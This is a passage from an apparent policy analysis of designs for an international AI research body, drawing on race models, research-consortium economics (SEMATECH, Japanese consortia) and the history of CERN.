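Hinloopen also describes conditions in which partners might agree to do less research. If fierce competition would pass all the gains on to customers, or if only the first inventor would make a profit, the partners can earn more by jointly cutting their research. Competition authorities would normally see this as harmful, but for someone who wants slower progress at the frontier, it might be the main attraction of a joint programme. However, the companies would be slowing down to protect profits, and could speed up again when that became more profitable.

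One large research partnership may not be better than several. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) found that in some circumstances, splitting an industry into exactly two competing ventures leads to lower prices than having a single venture. This mildly favors two rival blocs of AI research over one global body if the aim is cheap and useful products, but the model leaves out safety.

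The table describes firms that join an agreement, such as the members of SEMATECH, the American chip makers' research partnership. It fits two designs for an international body, an exclusive body that absorbs the companies' research and a safety-only body in which companies pool their safety work. Pooling safety work is promising. If safety methods spread easily and win few customers from competitors, each company has a reason to leave the work to the others, and joint funding should increase it.

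### A public laboratory alongside the companies

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model doesn't include an additional lab or an applied body, but one is easy to add. Suppose a public laboratory publishes research that cuts both firms' unit costs by 2. A then falls from 20 to 18, and a − A rises from 10 to 12. In both formulas, research is proportional to a − A, so each firm's own research rises by 20%. For rivals at β = 0.2, it rises from 2.63 to 3.16.

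Cheaper production leads the firms to sell more, which makes a further saving on each unit worth more to them. In the model, free public research therefore adds to private research and also encourages it. In reality, it could also replace some private research if the laboratory published what companies were about to discover themselves. A safety-only body could also encourage private research. A published method that made AI more reliable would make it easier to sell, which might give companies a reason to invest more in new models.

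The prediction changes if the laboratory shares its results only with members. O'Sullivan's *Less Is More?* analyses established firms that pool research before a newcomer decides whether to enter the market. If little of that research leaks to the newcomer, it may stay out because it could not make a profit. A members-only body might therefore reduce the number of AI developers without banning any, and that number is important in race models.

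### Races in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a weak team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone.

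A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the laggard could win by setting its own safety just below 0.6, which would be worth almost 0.6 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the laggard would overtake. The leader can prevent this by cutting its own safety to 0.6. The laggard would then need to go below 0.3 to win, which would be worth less to it than the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it gets from losing. The leader therefore wins with a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster.

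In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, a lead of 0.5 allows full safety, while a lead of 0.1 reduces safety to 0.2 and makes disaster 80% likely.

In this race model, an additional lab could cause harm without ever building the best AI system. If it came close behind the leading company, that company might cut its precautions to stay in front. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that an international lab would be two or three generations of AI systems behind, in which case it would put little pressure on anyone. A project far ahead of all others would have the most room for caution, although it is only an assumption of the race model that the project would use that room.

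Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. The next table shows the percentage chance of disaster under their formulas, with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that range evenly from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

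More teams usually mean more risk, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. Each team is also less likely to win, so it loses less by planning to be careless if it wins. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. Weak teams then take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues thought merging teams would generally help.

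More surprisingly, the race in the model becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' abilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut corners. The safest case in the table, in which teams don't know even their own abilities, is no longer realistic. In 2013 one could plausibly argue that teams were in effect ignorant of their abilities because nobody knew how hard AI was to build, but today's leading companies have a much better idea of where they stand.

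### When a small lead decides the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so in the two-state model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), a better performance only raises the chance of winning. The size of the increase depends on a parameter called decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, the state in front wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 88% if it is 10.

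When luck mostly determines who wins a race, cutting safety only slightly improves a state's chances, so states mostly don't do it. They become more tempted to cut safety as speed matters more relative to luck. This suggests that the danger is greatest late in a race, when everyone knows what to build and a little extra speed determines who builds it first.

Luck also affects whether openness is safer than secrecy. A state that learns it is far behind may stop competing, but states that learn they are close may both become reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger at low and moderate decisiveness, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer there, while secrecy is safer at high decisiveness. In the case they plotted, the switch came at a decisiveness of 6. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that, between moderate adversaries, the state that is behind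 holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up.

Two episodes from the Cold War illustrate the argument. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the US Air Force believed America was far behind. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. Honest disclosure might have prevented some of that build-up. But when the Soviet Union openly launched the first satellite in October 1957, it revealed a close contest, and the United States hurried to launch its own within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to fit their model, and the cases show states moving faster more clearly than they show states accepting a higher risk of accidents.

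A body that tested every country's AI and published the results might therefore ease a race with a clear leader but intensify a close one. This applies to all four designs and to an inspectorate that does no research.

### Do competitors really behave like this?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on people. They analysed the choices of 338 participants matched in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development and moved forward 1 step, or unsafe development and moved 1.5 steps for a higher immediate payment. Unsafe choices increased a player's own risk of a setback after winning or drawing the race, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round.

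The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices. In exploratory analysis, players were clearly more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, but this result was weaker and depended on how the statistical analysis was set up. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when a disaster would ruin everyone.

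Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, raise the more basic objection that real competitors, unlike those in one-off race models, can respond to each other over time. In their model, two companies continuously adjust their speed. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, representing progress in safety research, and disaster is possible only while the leading company's AI is above it. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

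If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, the only stable outcome of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study is for the leader to slow down and let safety catch up. At intermediate levels, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. A high risk can therefore lead the leader to slow down without a treaty, provided the companies recognise the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. If companies can hide new capabilities until release, restraint becomes harder, because one can build a large lead before the other reacts. In a one-off race, information only helps a team decide whether to gamble, but in a continuing race it also lets each company check that the other has kept to a slower pace. A continuing race seems closer to AI, where the same companies release one model after another. An international body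 with access to unreleased models could supply that information, although an inspectorate could too.

### How much knowledge leaks between AI companies

The economic model's prediction for a joint programme depends on whether β is above or below one half. Knowledge moves between AI companies in at least three ways, each with a different spillover.

Publication is the most obvious channel for spillover. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. The spillover of that idea was close to complete. But companies have become more secretive about their best systems. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method.

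People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. A researcher can't legally take code or a model's weights to a new employer, but can remember which approaches worked and which wasted months. Knowing what failed is especially useful because companies rarely publish their failures.

Finally, a developer can train its own model on the answers of another developer's model, a method called distillation. The new model may pick up useful behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. But the developer first needs access to the other model, so distillation helps it catch up more than it helps it take the lead.

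These channels show that β is well above zero, but they don't give a figure. Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, but that lag doesn't measure spillovers alone, because it also depends on the followers' own research and the chips they can get.

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin expected general, early-stage research to spill over more than work on specific products. In AI, this suggests that spillovers are high for basic ideas, such as the new architectures that Zhang and colleagues wanted their institute to study, and lower for the engineering of very large training runs. Joint planning would then increase basic research but might reduce engineering effort. Compute doesn't spill over, since two developers can't use the same chip at the same time.

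How long a discovery stays secret also matters. In the two-firm model, a discovery reaches the other firm before either sells anything, but an AI company that keeps a method secret for six months while it releases two new models has probably already collected much of the reward. A realistic β for frontier engineering may therefore be below one half even if nearly everything leaks eventually. β may also fall over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues noted in 2023 that scientists with a strong preference for openness led AI development, but thought states might push for more secrecy as the rewards became clearer.

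### Governments want more than profit

The firms in the economic model maximise profit, but governments may not. Even on purely economic grounds, governments could want different things from an international body. O'Sullivan points out that the value of joint research to a country depends on where its firms sell their products. If they export everything, the country gains only through their profits, and joint research is at least as good as competition at any level of spillover. If the country's own citizens buy the products, joint research is better only when spillovers are fairly high, because at low spillovers competition gives consumers cheaper products.

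Most members of an international AI body would buy far more frontier AI than they sell. They would have reason to want fast research and low prices, while a member home to the leading companies might care more about profits. The body could therefore face pressure from its members both to speed up and to slow down.

National security can matter more than either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. This is a case of what *Racing to the Precipice* calls high enmity. *Against Racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that racing isn't in the interest of even powerful nations, because its supporters underestimate the risks, overestimate the benefits and neglect the alternatives.

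Both could be right, since officials act on what they believe about a race. An international body might change those beliefs by studying the risks jointly, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested shared technology and joint projects as ways to reduce enmity. But a body of close allies would achieve less, because it would mainly build trust among countries that had little reason to race each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that the United States would presumably not have accepted the same risks in building the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain.

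### When AI does the research

The two-firm model and the early race models leave out automated AI research. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, the cost of research, γ, stays the same however much the firms discover. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each competitor's capability is fixed before the race starts.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that better AI makes research cheaper, so that γ falls from 2 to 1.5. At β = 0.8, each rival's research rises from 1.75 to 2.61, and each partner's from 3.13 to 5.13. The dividing line stays at one half, but cooperation now makes a larger difference. If cheaper research led to more discoveries, which made research cheaper again, a model with a single research stage would no longer describe the process.

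*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes this feedback in its model. The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts in every field. By then, the same amount of compute produces research ten times as fast. Three companies decide how much of their compute to use to make AI more capable. They want to win a commercial prize for reaching the end point early, but they share the risk of a catastrophe.

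When the companies race, they put half their compute into this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the competition until racing companies chose to put half their compute into the research, so these figures aren't forecasts. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead, the common rule cuts it to about 4%, a much smaller reduction.

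With four companies instead of three, the race in Gan's main example takes under 15 months and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%. This counts against adding a lab that wants the prize as much as the companies do, but a public lab with other aims might behave differently. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also found that spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms favours speed over safety, but that a cautious public entrant could improve matters in some settings.

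In Gan's model, if every company immediately published all its findings, the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule, since no one could get ahead by working faster. Kamien and colleagues predicted something similar for firms that share everything without joint budgets, and treated the lost progress as a drawback. An international body that published only its own research wouldn't have this effect, because the companies would still keep their findings secret from each other. Gan adds that even a short delay before publication would restore part of the race, and that rivals abroad could use whatever was published.

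The two newest models give different predictions for a safety-only body. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes restraint more likely, because a company that pauses can safely continue sooner. In Gan's, companies respond to better safety research by racing harder. If safety research became 25% more productive and companies kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But companies would raise the share of compute they devote to capabilities from 50% to 61%, so more powerful AI would arrive sooner and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 66%.

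## Statistical studies of research consortia

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, companies that plan their research together do more of it if spillovers are above one half and less if they are below. Economists have compared predictions like this with what happened when competitors formed research consortia, organisations that do or fund research for several member companies. Most of the evidence comes from computer chips and Japanese industry. The members usually kept their own laboratories and went on competing, as AI companies would if the international body were an additional lab, a safety-only body or an applied body.

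### SEMATECH and its members' budgets

In the 1980s American chip makers were losing ground to Japanese companies, which had pooled research with their government's help. Fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, responded in 1987 by forming SEMATECH to improve the methods and equipment for making chips. It spent about $200 million a year, and the US Defense Department paid just under half. Members contributed 1% of their chip sales, up to $15 million each, and lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff. SEMATECH didn't design or sell chips, and members could do as much of their own research as they liked.

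Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, considered two reasons why competitors might join SEMATECH. Their "commitment" hypothesis is that companies neglect research that leaks to rivals, and that membership commits them to paying for more of it. If so, members' total research spending should rise, by at most their dues. Their "sharing" hypothesis is that companies had been paying separately for the same work, which SEMATECH could do once for everyone, in which case total spending should fall.

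Irwin and Klenow used data on 71 American companies whose main business was chips, covering 689 firm-years (one company in one year) between 1970 and 1993. The sample included only 6 of the consortium's 14 members. Members' unadjusted average research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while other companies' rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. Some of the other companies' increase could have come from new, research-heavy companies entering the industry. They therefore adjusted for each company's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age and the ups and downs of the whole industry.

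After these adjustments, members spent less than the comparison with other companies predicted, by 1.0 to 1.8% of sales. Using 1.4% as a typical figure, Irwin and Klenow estimated that SEMATECH had lowered members' spending in 1991 by about $300 million and the industry's by 9%. They concluded that the sharing hypothesis fitted better. They also asked all 14 members, and five replied. Three said SEMATECH had not changed their total spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

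Despite its precise-looking figures, the comparison is limited evidence about causes. Companies chose whether to join, and those that joined may have been planning smaller spending increases anyway. The method also measures only the difference between members and other companies, so it cannot distinguish a cut by members from an increase by non-members who feared SEMATECH. Irwin and Klenow acknowledged both problems. They also found higher profits among members, but could not tell whether members had become more productive, which would have been better evidence about the technology.

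### How spending can fall while knowledge does not

Irwin and Klenow based their interpretation on effective research. In simplified form, their formula for a member of a consortium is

effective research = own research + θ × the consortium's budget

Here θ is the value that one member gets from each dollar the consortium spends. It can be small because every member uses the same results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies each do $100 million of research a year. Each then pays $10 million in dues to a consortium and the government matches the total, which gives the consortium $200 million. If θ is 0.15, each member gets knowledge worth $30 million.

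| Each member, in $ million a year | Without the consortium | With the consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Own research | 100 | 70 |
| Dues | 0 | 10 |
| Total spending | 100 | 80 |
| Knowledge from the consortium | 0 | 30 |
| Effective research | 100 | 100 |

The members spend 20% less on research and know as much as before. Together they save $200 million, but the government has spent $100 million, so taxpayers fund half of the saving. A member has no reason to put its savings back into research, because it had already stopped spending at the point where another dollar would not pay for itself, and the consortium has not changed that point.

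This last step holds only if the consortium's research replaces work that members would have done themselves. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, pointed out that the shared research might instead make members' own projects more worthwhile. For example, two companies might each need $30 million of preliminary research before spending another $20 million to develop their own product, which would bring in $45 million. Neither would go ahead alone, because it would spend $50 million to earn $45 million. If they split the preliminary research, each spends $35 million and makes a profit, and their total research spending rises from nothing to $70 million.

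Flamm and Wang also argued that lower spending does not prove the sharing hypothesis. Companies that jointly commit to research may agree to do less of it when spillovers are low, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. If sharing makes an industry more profitable, new companies may enter and do research, offsetting some of the members' cuts.

Flamm and Wang also found problems in Irwin and Klenow's data and results. Twelve of the 71 companies in the original sample did not directly make or design chips. The published article had swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. When Flamm and Wang reran the analysis with equal weight for each company, an estimate that Irwin and Klenow had reported as a fall of 1.04 percentage points came out at 0.01. A fall of about 1.5 points remained when larger companies were given more weight.

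Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, which made the results less clear. The estimated effect on members' spending ranged from a rise of 1.2 percentage points to a fall of 6.5, depending on which companies they included and how they weighted them. They still thought that SEMATECH had probably reduced members' spending somewhat, but they did not think the model captured the industry well. They were more confident that members valued the consortium, because members increased their payments after the government subsidy ended in 1996. Those payments don't show whether research sped up, since the partners in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model profit either way.

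SEMATECH most resembles a safety-only body that AI companies join and help fund, because SEMATECH worked on problems its members shared and left the products to them. If AI companies responded as Irwin and Klenow thought chip makers had, a shared safety institute would partly replace the companies' own safety teams. Total spending on safety research would then rise by less than the institute's budget, and the companies could spend the savings on more capable models. A government funding such an institute could guard against this by requiring members to keep up their own safety work.

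### The chip roadmap

SEMATECH's members may have spent less on research, but the chip industry sped up in the same decade. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, attributes part of this to a planning exercise that SEMATECH led. Chip makers introduce manufacturing technology in generations, each fitting smaller components onto a chip. Until the mid-1990s, a new generation arrived about every three years. In 1992, SEMATECH adopted a new strategy to cut the interval to two years.

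A new generation of chips needed many improvements at once, and different companies supplied them. A company that finished a better machine for printing circuits a year early would gain little if the materials it depended on were not ready. The chip makers and their suppliers therefore drew up a joint "roadmap" of which technologies the next generation would need and when each had to be ready. They also identified the missing technologies that could delay all the others, and put more research into those.

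The first official roadmap, in 1994, still assumed three-year intervals between generations, but the next generation arrived a year early. The 1997 roadmap adopted two-year intervals. After that, the exercise became international, and industry associations from the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan took part. Two-year intervals were still the norm when Flamm wrote.

Prices give some idea of how much this mattered. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by about 40% a year between 1991 and 1995 and about 62% a year between 1995 and 1999. Flamm attributes roughly half of the late-1990s decline to cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half to the shorter interval. The faster schedule therefore accounts for about 8 to 17% of the total decline. This estimate leaves out some gains in quality, since smaller components can also make a chip faster.

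It is harder to tell how much of the faster schedule came from the roadmap. Flamm has no comparison group, because every major chip maker in the world took part. Competition was also intensifying, which would have pushed companies to move faster anyway. The first generation to arrive early came before any official roadmap had called for it, so the roadmap may partly have recorded a change that was already under way. Flamm also helped devise the US government's policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies, so he was not a neutral observer. Still, his account of how coordination helped is plausible for a technology that needs many suppliers to be ready at the same time.

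Chipmakers' failure to slow down is more relevant to AI. Because new generations of chips were extremely expensive, some people in the industry repeatedly called for a return to a three-year cycle so that companies could earn more from each generation. Later roadmaps tentatively included this slower schedule for future years. No company kept to it, because any that slowed down alone would lose customers to rivals that did not. The forum included all the main producers and had apparently helped them speed up, but it had no way to hold them all to a slower schedule.

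An additional lab could have a similar effect if it published a common plan for AI chips, data centres and training methods, since suppliers and competitors would know what to prepare for. A safety-only body could instead draw up a roadmap for safety research and try to identify what must be ready before the next generation of models. But the chip makers' experience suggests that a shared schedule alone would not make companies wait for the safety work. An exclusive body would not face the same pressure if it really had no competitors.

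### Japan's government consortia

A single consortium like SEMATECH can't show which kinds of cooperation work best. Japan provides better evidence because its government sponsored hundreds of consortia in fields from food to telecommunications, and many companies joined several.

*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997), the first large statistical study of consortia in Japan, found that companies that often joined consortia spent more on research and got more out of it, partly because more knowledge passed between members. The evidence for higher research productivity is stronger than the evidence for higher spending. Supplementary tables (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1998) show that each additional consortium was associated with roughly 2 to 5% more US patents for a given amount of research spending. The increase in spending was only about 1.4% per consortium after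 adjusting for changes from year to year, and it practically vanished when each company was compared only with itself over time. This suggests that companies that were already spending heavily joined more consortia.

Their next study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002), looked at about 145 consortia that started between 1980 and 1992. Branstetter and Sakakibara matched each consortium's goals to categories of patents, with help from patent officials. They then counted members' patents in those categories before, during and after the project, and compared them with the patents of similar companies that had not joined. This comparison deals with the objection that governments set up consortia in fields that are about to advance quickly anyway, since patents in such a field should rise for outsiders too.

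US patents in the target field rose for outsiders too, but more for members. In the strictest version of the comparison, membership increased these patents by about 5%, and the advantage lasted. The gain is modest, and the companies were still not a random sample. The researchers also knew that many companies ran their own research alongside a promising consortium, but could not measure it, so part of the 5% may come from extra work that the consortium prompted but did not carry out.

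Members' advantage in patenting shrank in the years when most consortia were ending and grew again afterwards. Before 1990, patents that came directly out of a consortium's work often belonged to the consortium, and Branstetter and Sakakibara suspected that companies held back useful discoveries until the project was over so that they could patent them themselves. AI companies seconding staff to an international body would have the same temptation, and they could keep training methods secret more easily than companies can delay patents.

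Branstetter and Sakakibara then asked which consortia did best. Because the same company often took part in several, they could compare its results in one consortium with its results in another. They looked at three features in particular:

- **Potential spillovers.** They compared the fields in which members held patents and gave each pair of companies a score from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same mix of fields). Consortia of companies with similar technology did clearly better. By their estimates, a typical step up in similarity (one standard deviation) went with about 14% more growth in US patents.
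- **Rivalry between members.** They counted how often members sold competing products. More rivalry usually went with fewer patents, but the effect was not statistically clear in the strictest test, and it even changed direction in a smaller sample.
- **Basic research.** Japanese research managers rated how basic or applied each project was. The more basic projects did better, although these ratings covered only 53 consortia and came from people who had taken part.

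The first and third results fit the theory well. Companies with similar technology can use each other's discoveries, and basic research is useful to all of them long before it affects anyone's sales. A consortium's budget made surprisingly little difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that design matters more than money, but admit that poor budget data could also explain the weak effect.

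A study of Japanese robotics supports the view that a consortium's design affects its results. Lechevalier, Ikeda and Nishimura (2007), in *The Effect of Government Consortia on R&D Productivity of Firms*, measured patent quality by indicators such as how often later patents cited them. Government consortia had no effect on quality between 1991 and 1997 but a positive one between 1998 and 2004, after the economics ministry had replaced scattered projects with a more coherent programme. The timing is consistent with the new design having helped, although other things also changed in robotics over those years. Toyota and Sony, two of the most important companies in the field, never took part in the projects studied. Some robot makers seemed unwilling to reveal what they knew, and the leading AI companies might stay away for the same reason.

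### Why the American and Japanese results differ

SEMATECH seems to have reduced its members' research spending, whereas the early Japanese work found a small increase. *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development* (Sakakibara, 1999) proposed an explanation. Members from a single industry do similar research, so they can save money by sharing it. Members from different industries have more to teach each other, but a company must do its own research before it can understand and use what a very different company knows.

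Sakakibara studied 267 Japanese companies. She looked at 155 of them for up to six years before and after they joined their first consortium, and compared them with similar companies that had not joined. A company's research spending fell by 34% when all the members came from one industry and rose by 38% in the most diverse consortia. Most Japanese consortia were quite diverse, and the average effect was an increase of 10 to 13%.

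The direction of these effects makes sense, but their size is hard to believe. Sakakibara measured a company's entire research spending, and one consortium normally concerned only a small part of it. A company may also have joined a diverse consortium because it was about to expand into a new field, in which case it would have spent more anyway.

The two Japanese results also seem to conflict. Diverse consortia led members to spend more, yet members with similar technology produced more patents. Both can be true because spending is an input and patents are closer to an output. Companies with similar technology may learn a lot from each other with less spending and effort than companies with different technology. Patents are an imperfect measure of effective research, since companies keep some discoveries secret and many patents are worthless. For AI, a better measure would be the compute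 a company needs to reach a fixed score on a test, but companies don't usually publish that.

The leading AI companies use similar technology and compete for the same customers. The Japanese evidence is fairly encouraging for pooling their basic research on safety, because the potential spillovers are high and the work is far from any particular product. It is less encouraging for pooling the engineering of their next models, which is applied work between close rivals. An applied body would probably have a more varied membership of hospitals, software companies and equipment makers. Sakakibara's results suggest that its members would do more research of their own, most of it presumably in medicine or another applied field.

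### When international science broke down

Consortia add cooperation to the ordinary exchange of ideas among scientists. The First World War disrupted that exchange, which makes it possible to study its value. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) examined what happened after 1914, when the war cut scientists off from colleagues and journals on the other side. Allied scientists kept boycotting those from Germany and its wartime partners for years after the fighting stopped. Scientists cited recent research from abroad less often, and the titles of papers from the two sides became less similar.

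Because war harms science in many other ways, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research before the war with others who had relied on the best research from their own side. Those who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in leading journals, produced less research that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The loss was about twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

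This is stronger causal evidence than the consortium studies provide, because scientists did not choose to lose access. The two groups may still have differed in other ways, such as how many foreign friends and collaborators they had. The study also concerns access to published research in the early twentieth century, so it can't show how much a new institution would add today, when anyone can read most AI papers online within days.

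The result matters most for whether a body publishes its findings. An additional lab that published its best work could help researchers everywhere, including those at the leading companies. An exclusive body that kept its methods secret would slow outsiders down, which may be the intention, but it could also lose access to good foreign ideas if other countries did the same. A body limited to close allies carries the same risk. Such restrictions would also hold back AI safety researchers, unless the body shared safety research separately.

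### Large teams and small teams

A pooled project also tends to be large. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) examined whether large teams produce a different kind of work from small ones, using more than 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software from 1954 to 2014.

Wu and colleagues measure how disruptive a paper is by looking at how later papers cite it. If later papers cite it without citing the older papers it was based on, it has probably replaced them and counts as disruptive. If they cite it together with those older papers, it has more likely developed an existing idea. The score is the number of later papers of the first kind minus the number of the second kind, divided by the number of later papers that cite the paper or anything in its reference list. It ranges from −1 to 1.

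Wu and colleagues found that the larger the team, the less disruptive its work, with a steady decline as team size increased. Large teams built on recent, popular ideas and attracted attention quickly, while small teams drew more on older, less familiar work and their successes often took longer. Differences between topics explained only a small part of this. Most of the pattern remained when Wu and colleagues followed the same people between large and small teams.

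That makes it less likely that different kinds of people simply prefer different kinds of team. But nobody assigned the scientists to teams at random, and a researcher may join a large team because the project calls for developing a known idea. A long reference list also lowers a paper's score, even if the paper's idea is new, because later authors have more chances to cite something on the list.

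AI has needed both new ideas and the engineering to develop them. Eight people wrote the transformer paper, and much larger teams later built on it. An exclusive body that merged the leading companies into one large project might therefore keep engineering larger models for some time while producing fewer new ideas to replace them. It could reduce that loss by giving many small groups their own compute and letting them disagree with the main project.

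## CERN, ITER and the Human Brain Project

SEMATECH and Japan's consortia brought together companies that were already competing. Governments have also paid for large research projects in fields where no company was yet a serious competitor. These projects are closer to what most people imagine when they call for a CERN for AI. Three of them had very different results. CERN became the world's leading particle-physics laboratory. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France, will start about 18 years late under its current plan. The Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate the brain on a computer, changed its aims after neuroscientists protested.

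### CERN's founding bargain

Around the Second World War, many of Europe's best physicists left for the United States, which was building accelerators that no single European country could afford. According to CERN's *Our History*, the founders wanted to stop this loss of talent and help unite post-war Europe. Twelve states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and the organization formally began in 1954, once enough of them had ratified the convention.

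Each CERN member pays a share based on its national income. The convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, describes less obvious commitments. Members accept that CERN may spend little of their money with companies in their own countries. Some pay their dues from the foreign-policy budget, which governments are less likely to cut. Several closed national physics laboratories and sent the staff and money to CERN, so part of its growth replaced research they would otherwise have done at home.

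### One machine for everyone

An accelerator speeds up particles and smashes them into each other or into a target. Collisions with more energy can produce heavier particles, but ten small accelerators can't combine their energy in a single collision. So a country with a tenth of the necessary budget couldn't do a tenth of the research.

CERN's Proton Synchrotron started up in November 1959 and was briefly the world's most powerful accelerator. Later CERN machines led to the discovery of the W and Z particles in 1983 and the Higgs boson in 2012. Most of the scientists who use these machines are employed elsewhere. Schopper (2015), in *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN*, counted about 11,000 outside users but only about 100 research physicists among CERN's 2,300 staff. An AI body with the same division of labour would mainly be a data centre where very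 good engineers support outside researchers.

Schopper directed CERN from 1981 to 1988, when its council fixed the total budget at a roughly constant level and left the managers free to decide how to spend it, including how to divide it between construction and running costs. CERN escaped the swings common in national science budgets, but the council set the level well below what the director had asked for. To build LEP, the large collider of the 1980s, CERN had to shut down other unique experiments and borrow from its own pension fund. Water broke into LEP's tunnel during the digging and delayed the project by about a year. CERN had to cover the extra cost from the same budget, and the managers adopted the slogan "time is our contingency".

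The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which replaced LEP, was late too. In 1996 CERN's council planned to start it in 2005. It first ran in September 2008, broke down nine days later and produced its first collisions in November 2009.

The delay did little harm to CERN's position, because nobody else had a comparable machine. The United States had begun an even larger collider, but Congress cancelled it in 1993. Schopper blames this partly on American officials who never decided whether they wanted a common project or a display of American superiority. When European and Japanese representatives asked whether they could still discuss the design, the head of the US delegation told them to join or stay out. Frazier adds that CERN was planning a similar collider at nearly one-eighth of the cost. CERN's plan was cheaper partly because it could reuse LEP's 27-kilometre tunnel.

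American physicists would have carried on without CERN, and their Fermilab had the world's most powerful collider until the LHC overtook it. After 1993, though, nobody else was building a collider as powerful as the LHC, so CERN very probably brought the discovery of the Higgs boson forward by years.

### The Web, trained people and suppliers

CERN's best-known side effect is the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee proposed there in 1989 to help scientists share information. In 1993 CERN let everyone use the software for free. That same year the University of Minnesota announced licence fees for a rival system, Gopher, which then lost ground. Someone else would probably have built something like the Web eventually, but CERN's habit of giving its work away helped this version spread.

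In *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016) estimated the value of the collider's more predictable benefits. They gave each of 19 uncertain quantities a range of plausible values and drew from those ranges 10,000 times. Benefits exceeded costs in about 90% of the draws. The expected net gain was €2.9 billion, on a cost of €13.5 billion between 1993 and 2025.

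| Benefit of the LHC | Estimated value, € billion | Main basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training of students and young researchers | 5.5 | Higher pay over their careers |
| Technology | 5.4 | Free software and suppliers' extra profits |
| Knowledge for its own sake | 3.2 | Survey of what people would pay |
| Visits, media coverage and websites | 2.1 | Value of people's time and travel |
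| Scientific papers | 0.3 | Time that other scientists spend on papers citing the LHC |

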